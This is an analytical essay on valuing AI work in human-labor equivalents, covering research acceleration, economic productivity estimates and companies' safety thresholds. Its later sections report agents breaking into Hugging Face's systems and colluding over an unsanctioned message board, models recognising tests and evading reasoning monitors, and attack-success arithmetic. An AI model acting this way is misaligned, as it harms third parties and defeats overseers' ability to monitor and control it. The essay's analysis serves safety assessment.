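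Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share is below half. If it were exactly half, the acceleration factor would be 2/1.5, or about 1.3. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. If Anthropic would have bought the extra chips without AI, they are a separate cause, but if it bought them only because faster researchers could use them, AI deserves part of the credit.

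A labor multiplier instead measures how many times as fast people would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Because labor is only one input, the labor multiplier must exceed the resulting acceleration factor.

Cotra works backward from a doubling of overall progress. AI capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, which use that power more efficiently. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth and only they have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. With equal weights on the two and fixed computing power, the labor multiplier is the square of the algorithmic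 speedup, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to about 10.

| Assumption | Labor multiplier needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, labor to the power 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 4 |
| Bottleneck formula, s = 0.6 | 6 |
| Cotra, allowing for training compute | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, allowing also for harder ideas | about 10 |
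| Poor substitution (σ = 0.5) | no finite amount |

The first two rows and the last apply the doubling to research output, while Cotra's rows start from overall capabilities, which explains much of the difference between the two groups. The target matters just as much, since the multiplier in the second row falls from 4 to 2.9 if AI's own acceleration factor is 1.7 instead of 2.

Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to 10, but this is weak support for the figure of 10. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a survey result of 4x, including what the question was and how long people spent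 answering it.

A multiplier of ten means it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. Cotra also warns against picturing it as ten times as many researchers, who would achieve less because they would have to divide the work and coordinate. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Converting a headcount to a labor multiplier therefore requires one discount, and converting that multiplier to an acceleration factor requires another.

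### When a headcount is useful

Headcounts do convey scale. Most people can't picture 19 trillion tokens, but they can compare 7 million workers with the 2.1 million at the world's largest employer. Some conclusions also hold despite the enormous uncertainty. For example, an AI company that learned to automate research tasks would have enough digital workers to do them. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI labs at around 10,000, and even the low end of its interval, 400,000 digital workers, is 40 times as many.

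Such a comparison shows how much work could be available, but it predicts results poorly. The 400,000 AI workers would share computing power for experiments, repeat one another's mistakes and wait for the same decisions. The word "workers" also suggests employees who do whole jobs, but the calculation includes only tasks that the AI can already do.

Person-years are most accurate for large jobs that split easily. Suppose an archive has three million pages of handwritten parish registers, and a trained reader needs ten minutes to transcribe a page. Transcribing them all would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. Each page can be transcribed independently, so it makes little difference whether 250 readers do the work in a year or AI running in a data center does it in a weekend. Archivists can check a random sample of pages, which would also reveal whether every copy of the model misreads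 the same letter. If the archive had planned to hire readers, "250 person-years of transcription, less the time spent on checking" is a fair description of what AI did.

An acceleration factor is more informative for a research program or a new product, provided that whoever reports it also publishes its inputs. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how researchers spend their time and how the company divides its computing power. The time records would help outsiders estimate s in the bottleneck formula, and the computing records would show how much of a speedup came from extra experiments. They add that no single measure is enough. If a company reports ten times as many AI workers but its researchers still spend half the week waiting for experiments, the waiting time is the better guide to how soon the next model will arrive.

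## Estimating economic effects from labor equivalents

The simplest way to value saved hours in money is to multiply them by the wage of the people who would have done the work. If AI saves three hours a week for a bookkeeper who earns $40 an hour, the saving is $120 a week. To estimate the effect on a whole economy, economists add up the gains on every kind of task, giving more weight to tasks that cost employers more.

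### Adding up the tasks

Economists usually do this with a result known as Hulten's theorem. Each task adds to the economy's productivity:

share of all costs × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of all wages and AI makes it five times as fast. This speedup contributes 0.02 × ln 5, or 3.2%. If firms take ten years to adopt the AI, that is about 0.3% a year.

Using the logarithm assumes that people buy more of a service as it gets cheaper, so that its share of total spending stays the same. If firms want no more bookkeeping than before, the gain is only four fifths of 2%, or about 1.6%. The assumption makes little difference to the estimate when AI speeds up a task by 10%, but it doubles the estimate for a fivefold speedup.

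### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies this method to 100,000 conversations. Claude read each transcript and estimated how long the work would have taken a competent professional with all the relevant context, and how long the user had spent on it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken a person 1.4 hours and cost $55 in labor, and AI reduced the time by about 80%.

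Anthropic then took each occupation's tasks from the O\*NET database and had Claude estimate how much working time each task takes. It weighted each speedup by that time and by the occupation's share of US wages, and assumed no speedup for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. By this estimate, if the whole economy adopted AI over ten years, labor productivity (output per hour worked) would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, roughly doubling its recent growth. If AI made every affected task five times faster, those tasks would have to make up about 11% of all wages to produce that gain (0.18 ÷ ln 5).

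Anthropic presents this estimate as an exercise, not a forecast. The estimate assumes models stay as they were in autumn 2025, so it is too low if they improve. Other problems make it too high. The transcripts don't show the time people spend checking or finishing the work after the conversation ends. In one case, Claude estimated that a user had completed 4.5 hours of curriculum development in 11 minutes, which is barely enough time to read the result. People also tend to bring Claude the jobs it does well, but the calculation applies the same speedup to every job of that type.

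Claude's time estimates are informative but rough. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times, giving Claude only the title and description of each task. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

In January, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation with a million chat conversations and a million records from its API, the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

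| Assumption | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Same method as before | 1.8 points |
| Speedups reduced for failed tasks | 1.2 (chat) or 1.0 (API) |
| Tasks within a job are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Poor substitutes, and reduced for failed tasks | 0.8 (chat) or 0.6 (API) |
| Tasks within a job are good substitutes (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Same method, counting very rare tasks too | about 5 |

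The 1.8 in the first row does not independently confirm the earlier result. Anthropic had to decide how often a task must appear before its speedup counts, and it chose the cutoff that reproduced the earlier figure. Without that cutoff, the same conversations give about 5 points.

The reduction for failed tasks may also be too small. Anthropic multiplied each speedup by the success rate, which is reasonable if workers know in advance which parts of a task AI can do. If they find out only after trying, as in the delegation formula, a task with a fivefold speedup and a success rate of two thirds takes 53% of its original time on average (20% for the attempt and 33% for redoing failed work). The 1.8 points then fall to about 0.7, before any allowance for bottlenecks.

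In June, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of users because conversations alone had shown it little about how AI affects the rest of their work.

### Work done only because it is cheap

Suppose a chess club would pay at most $5 for an index of its old newsletters. An archivist would charge $60, and an AI does it for $1. The AI makes the club $4 better off, because without it the club would have gone without an index. Valuing the work at human wages gives a saving of $59, almost 15 times the club's actual gain.

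The size of the error depends on how many customers would have paid the old price. Suppose 100 clubs each now have an AI make an index. Ten of them used to pay an archivist $60 each, and the other 90 would have paid no more than $5 each.

| What the analyst counts | Gain |
|---|---|
| All 100 indexes, at the archivist's price | $5,900 |
| Only the ten indexes that clubs paid for before | $590 |
| What the clubs gain | $950 |

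This is an example of METR's rule that the gain in value lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. METR notes that the rule matches a classic result about price indices when people respond to a price change by buying a different mix of goods. An analyst who doesn't know what customers would have paid can value each extra job at half the fall in price. This is accurate if customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between the old price and the new. Here the estimate would be far too high, because most of the clubs barely wanted an index.

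Even the $590 is a gain for the whole economy only if the archivists find other work worth as much. Otherwise, part of the clubs' savings is lost income for the archivists.

Anthropic's estimate of $55 per conversation has the same weakness, since few people would hire a professional for every question they ask a chatbot. The company's economy-wide estimate is less affected because it weights tasks by the time paid workers already spend on them.

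### Value that hours leave out

Valuing AI work at human wages can also understate its worth. If an AI drafts a contract no faster than a lawyer would but catches a clause that would have cost the client $50,000, it has saved the client money but no hours. Similarly, a nurse in a remote clinic may need a specialist's opinion at three in the morning. The specialist's 20 minutes would cost perhaps $50, but no specialist is available at any price. The value of the AI's answer depends on how it affects the patient, and could be thousands of dollars, or negative if the answer is wrong.

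Official statistics also miss some of this value. RAND, a US research institute, explains that gross domestic product (GDP) largely leaves out the benefit of free services such as search engines and chatbots, and that statisticians find it hard to measure new products and rapid improvements in quality. When they miss an improvement, they can overstate inflation and therefore understate growth. In the chess-club example, spending on indexes falls from $600 to $100 even though ten times as many clubs have one. If statisticians treat the AI index as a new product rather than a cheaper version of the old one, they record a shrinking trade.

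### More code, fewer extra releases

Programmers leave records at every stage of their work, so researchers can measure how much of a rise in activity reaches the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

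| Measure | Level with AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that valued the extra lines of code at a programmer's hourly rate would report a gain of more than 1,600%, while its releases rose by 30%. The true gain in output may be somewhat more than 30%, because each release may contain more than before and Demirer and colleagues could not measure how agents working on their own affect releases.

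Developers might also adopt AI just as they start a busy project, which would inflate all the figures. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%, so timing can explain only a small part of the increase.

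Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming in and the human effort applied to it, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people. In their model, developers using autocomplete write 228% more lines of code, but this raises releases by only about 9%. An unlimited supply of code would raise them by only 9.5% if nothing else changed. The model is highly simplified, and agents have already raised releases by more than this because they also help at later stages.

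Publishing more software has not led people to use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps did not receive more ratings in total during their first three months. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Neither ratings nor downloads measure the value of software that firms write for their own use.

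*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines a single company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Developers' own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest occurred across all developers at once, and the study can't determine how much of it AI caused.

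If the company valued the extra pull requests at what an engineer usually costs per pull request, it could claim to have gained one extra engineer for each one it employs. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra ones were not just smaller pieces of the same work. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code was worth.

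### What shows up in national statistics

So far, AI has raised US GDP mainly by increasing demand, through data-center construction and a stock market boom, rather than through the work it does. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data-center construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The 0.3% is small because most of the equipment is imported. These estimates exclude productivity gains, so building a data center would have added just as much to GDP even if it were never used. Furman believes productivity gains are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

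In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and two colleagues find that US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national total, because if AI were behind the rise in productivity, the industries that use it most should have gained most. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that they have not. It also attributes the current rise to falling hours, and the rise in the 1990s to growing output. Hours could be falling because firms are using AI to manage with fewer staff, but that too should be most visible in the industries that use AI most.

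These findings don't refute Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year, because that estimate is an average over a decade that ends with universal adoption. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

### How far the remaining tasks limit growth

Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, describes estimates of AI's effect ranging from a few percent of GDP over a decade to considerably more if AI speeds up innovation. Much of the disagreement is about which tasks AI will take over and how much the economy depends on the rest.

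*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, uses the same basic method as Anthropic but assumes that AI will affect about 5% of tasks within ten years and reduce their costs by about 15%. Under these assumptions, total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) rises by about 0.7% over the decade, compared with Anthropic's equivalent figure of 1.1% a year. Acemoglu also expects AI to save less on messy tasks.

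Charles Jones of Stanford emphasizes weak links, meaning that a chain of tasks produces only as much as its weakest task allows. Anthropic quotes Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In the extreme case, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI then does a share s of the work instantly and people move to the remaining tasks, the bottleneck formula gives output of 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

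| Share of work that AI does | Output (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | no limit from labor |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. By this formula, even an AI that did all of them for free would raise output by only about 50%.

Economists who expect very large gains can accept this formula, because they expect AI and robots to keep taking over the remaining tasks until almost none need people. Korinek and Suh, whose 2024 work Demirer and colleagues summarize, model a race between automation and the building of new capital as AI approaches the ability to do all human work. Once machines can do every essential task, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, though land and other things in fixed supply still could. Innovation could add to the gains. Carollo and colleagues think AI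 already appears to be speeding up research, citing as an example AlphaFold, an AI system biologists use to study proteins.

Slow early growth is consistent with both views. In the formula, raising AI's share of the work from 5% to 15% increases output by 12%, while raising it from 89% to 99% multiplies output by 11. The difference between the views may therefore appear later in national productivity figures than in most other data.

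If weak links persist, activity should keep growing much faster than finished output, and pay should rise for people who do the scarce work. Anthropic notes that Gans and Goldfarb argue automating part of a job can raise workers' incomes in this way until AI can do the whole job. If AI is replacing nearly all tasks, finished output should begin to catch up with activity, and whole processes should run with hardly any staff. Wages should eventually face downward pressure even in jobs that were once bottlenecks.

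Demirer and colleagues' results for successive coding tools give early evidence on this. With autocomplete, pull requests rose 31% as much as commits did, and with agents that work alongside developers, they rose 60% as much. Releases rose 28% as much as commits with autocomplete but only 19% as much with these agents, though the release estimates are less precise. The newer tools seem to have eased the bottleneck in preparing changes for review, but not yet the one in releasing finished software.

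## Judging danger from labor equivalents

AI companies also use human-labor equivalents to judge danger, especially the danger that AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, says that if research accelerates greatly, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people can deal with them, and people could lose control of the AI.

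### Thresholds in assistants and years

OpenAI has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. OpenAI has to tighten security when a model reaches High, and has to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

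These thresholds date from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still applying the High threshold in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first externally released OpenAI model to meet that threshold.

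In February 2026, Anthropic worded its threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate at which capabilities advance.

The two readings require very different amounts of labor. The table compares these amounts with OpenAI's thresholds, using the Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights and a fixed supply of computing power.

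| Threshold | Labor multiplier | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High: one assistant per researcher | 2 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's, if it meant researchers' productivity | 2 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's, as clarified | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI's Critical | 25 | 5 |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers. The first row counts an assistant's labor as equal to a researcher's, which is generous. The third treats research output and overall capabilities as the same thing, and Cotra's fuller calculation gives a multiplier of about 10 for that row.

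OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). Taken literally, that is three assistants per researcher and a labor multiplier of 4, enough to double the pace of research in this simple model. But if the three days are the time humans would need to do everything researchers delegate, they probably include work that nobody would have done by hand, and they leave out the time researchers spend giving instructions and checking results. We therefore can't tell from a figure like this whether OpenAI has crossed a threshold, even one that OpenAI defines as a number of assistants.

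In 2024, Anthropic used a simpler measure, testing whether models could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, it separated the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research from the one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR later put at about 12 hours, had not crossed the first threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. The pace of progress is closer to what Anthropic is worried about than task length is, but a company can measure acceleration only after it has begun.

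Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company use its own experience as evidence. For misuse, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to get dangerous results from a model. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google does into speeding up AI research, so it may judge that danger partly by how much AI has accelerated its own work. The September 2025 version set one level at the ability to fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at a similar cost. Unlike OpenAI at its Critical threshold, Google can keep developing a model that reaches its research levels, but it must secure the model and reduce the risk before releasing it or using it internally in high-risk ways.

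### A halt at two months

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive and that nobody could measure it. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how many months "several" is. The post also notes that OpenAI used outside evaluators for two of the three categories in the GPT-5.5 system card, but not for self-improvement.

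The delay is a serious problem. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before it could confirm it had crossed the line. OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, should give earlier warning, but someone would have to decide when a model qualifies.

The post proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks, as evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. Two months is 334 working hours, about three doublings from a 40-hour horizon. That would take about 11 months at the latest reported pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or about 21 months at the long-run pace of seven months per doubling.

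This rule would be easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's, but it would depend on the least accurate part of METR's scale, where the human times are estimates. If those estimates were too long by a factor of 2.3, a model would trigger the halt at a true horizon of 145 hours, and if they were too short by the same factor, at 770 hours. At the latest pace, horizons would take almost nine months to grow from 145 to 770 hours.

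A company could allow for such errors by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level. Google sets such thresholds to flag models that could reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. Suppose a company expressed its threshold as a time horizon and tested its models every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024. At the latest pace, horizons would grow 3.2-fold between tests, so the threshold would have to be less than a third of the dangerous level, and lower still to allow for measurement error.

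### Dating the first automated coder

Some forecasters use time horizons to predict when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures model, from the group behind AI 2027, extends the trend in time horizons to estimate the arrival date of the first Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company.

The forecast depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before. There is a good argument that doublings will eventually speed up, since steady doubling never reaches the infinite horizon of an AI that can do everything human experts can, but there is little evidence on how fast they will speed up. According to the January 2026 note from METR, changing this assumption, called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" in the model, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

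A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Forecasters must also decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and the table gives two possible values.

| Each doubling takes | Years until a horizon of 10 person-years | Years until a horizon of 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| The same time | 2.7 | 4.7 |
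| 10% less than the last | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In the last row, doubling times shorten so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after exactly three years, so the horizon an automated coder needs hardly affects the date. In the first row, changing that requirement moves the date by more than six years.

Another year of data would barely help to distinguish the three assumptions. Under them, the horizons after 12 months would be about 320, 400 and 580 hours, which differ by less than a factor of two, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone covered a factor of 11. The earliest of these dates might pass before the measurements could clearly show which assumption was right.

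Forecasts that cover only a few doublings are more reliable, but they can still be years off. In the same note, METR stood by its earlier extrapolation that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2030. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in late 2026, AI would reach one month by early 2028 even at the long-run pace. Even a correct date for reaching a horizon would not be the date an automated coder arrives, because replacing staff also requires handling messy tasks, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. For planning safeguards, the early end of the range matters more than the middle, because a company that prepares for 2028 and has to wait loses much less than one that prepares for 2040 and is 12 years late.

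### When one success is enough

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has also estimated time horizons for cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. That estimate is a year old, and time horizons on METR's software tasks have recently doubled about twice as fast.

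OpenAI doesn't define its cyber thresholds in hours of human labor. According to its update on Astra, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involvement, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. GPT-6.2 Sol, the other model in the November system card, meets this threshold but doesn't reach even High for self-improvement, so no single time horizon could classify it correctly in both categories.

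A 50% horizon can greatly understate danger when failures cost little. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt. In 50 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

An attacker might have a use for an AI that fails 19 times out of 20, even though an employer would have no use for such a worker. On a success curve with a typical slope (b = 0.6), tasks with a 5% success rate are 30 times as long as those with a 50% success rate. An AI that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would therefore have a 5% chance on tasks of about 60 hours. This is an extrapolation, but it shows how much capability a 50% figure can leave out.

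The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one model usually aren't. If the AI succeeds half the time against one system in ten and never against the others, its average success rate is still 5%. But 50 attempts on a randomly chosen system would then have only a 10% chance of breaking in. An attacker who doesn't care which system they break into can try others, and will probably find a weak one within a few dozen.

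Failures also have to go unnoticed. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out, the AI succeeds before that happens only about a third of the time:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%

Better detection can therefore reduce the danger a lot even if the AI's horizon keeps growing, but a test in which nobody is watching for intruders can't measure that effect.

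Measuring a model's help in hours saved also leaves out people who could not do the work at all. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical risks if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training, compared with the tools of 2021. Such help might save an expert a week, but that week would be a very poor measure of the change in danger, because a beginner who would never have finished has no human time to save, just as there is none for a problem that nobody has solved.

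### When every step has to work

Other harmful projects need a long series of successes. If a plan has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A time horizon already accounts for the steps within a test task, but an AI that usually completes each part of a project may still fail to complete the whole project.

Whether the AI can try a step again makes a big difference.

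| A plan of 20 steps, each with a 90% success rate | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 12% |
| Two independent attempts at each step | 82% |
| Two attempts, but one step needs something the AI cannot get | 0% |

The second row assumes that the AI notices when a step has failed and that the failure does no lasting damage. This is often true of writing software, because a program that crashes can be run again. It is less true of deceiving a person, who may become suspicious after one clumsy attempt.

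In the third row, the AI might lack a material, access to a building or another person's cooperation. A longer time horizon on software tasks doesn't remove these limits. METR's note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. A person working with the AI may be able to supply what is missing, so a safety assessment has to cover what the two can do together.

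Several agents can also divide a chain among themselves. METR investigated OpenAI's agents after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers.

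If agents share what they find, only one of them has to succeed at each step. If ten agents each have an independent 20% chance of completing a step, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. METR's time horizons come from agents that work alone, so they don't measure the benefit of sharing, and multiplying the horizon by the number of agents wouldn't measure it either.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

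In software security, the amount of work AI does can be a poor guide to harm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities were recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

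Suppose each of the roughly 50,000 extra flaws would have taken an expert 40 hours to find. AI would have done about 1,000 person-years of work, but only 14 of those would have gone into finding flaws that attackers exploited. The other 986 don't measure harm, and much of that work may have made software safer, because the flaws existed whether or not anyone recorded them, and software makers can only fix the ones they know about.

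The steady share doesn't prove that harm stayed the same, however. Attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, or about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the damage either, since one flaw in a program that every hospital uses can do more harm than hundreds in programs that hardly anyone runs.

The safety gained from extra security work depends partly on how fast others can repair the flaws it finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. If AI finds twice as many flaws, the person-years of security work double, even if maintainers fix no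 more than before. Until a repair reaches users, anyone else who finds the same flaw can exploit it. A hospital would learn more about its risk from the number and age of serious unrepaired flaws in its own systems than from the hours of work that went into finding them.

### When limited ability is the main safeguard

One of Anthropic's risk reports on its models claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed this claim in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

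METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is considered safe mainly because its ability is limited, the upper estimate of that ability matters most. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval extending to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate is the better guide for planning office work, but a safety argument that would fail at 66 hours is not enough to establish that Opus 4.6 is safe.

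Even that upper end assumes that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's framework defines sandbagging as performing differently in tests than under real conditions, and says that evaluators should either find ways to overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. This makes a poor result weaker evidence of low ability, though it doesn't prove that the model performed below its ability.

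The tests also have to cover the abilities that would make a misaligned model dangerous, such as avoiding detection. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A time horizon measured on programming tasks would not reveal such a change. The safety argument has to include how often the model can get a harmful action past a monitor, and even a rate well below 50% matters if the model would have many chances.

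A finding of limited ability also goes out of date quickly. At the latest reported pace, the longest horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold from July to December. Anthropic could reassess each new model, but eventually the finding will no longer hold, and safety will depend on how well people can supervise the models.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers increase the need because they produce more code, experiments and decisions per day, and because faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. They could also reduce the need by making fewer errors than people, or help meet it by checking each other's work. Chan and colleagues recommend recording how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how many defects they later find in its work, and how often AI systems try to subvert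 controls. A rise in both high-stakes use and defects would be seriously concerning.

Labor figures are useful here for estimating how much work there is to check. Kahn's figure of three days of AI work for each day of a researcher's work comes to 24 hours of human time per eight-hour day. If checking takes a tenth of that time, each researcher needs 2.4 hours a day for it, and if it takes a quarter, six hours. If the agents then did twice as much work, checking at the quarter rate would take 12 hours a day, and a third of the work would go unchecked even if researchers did nothing but check.
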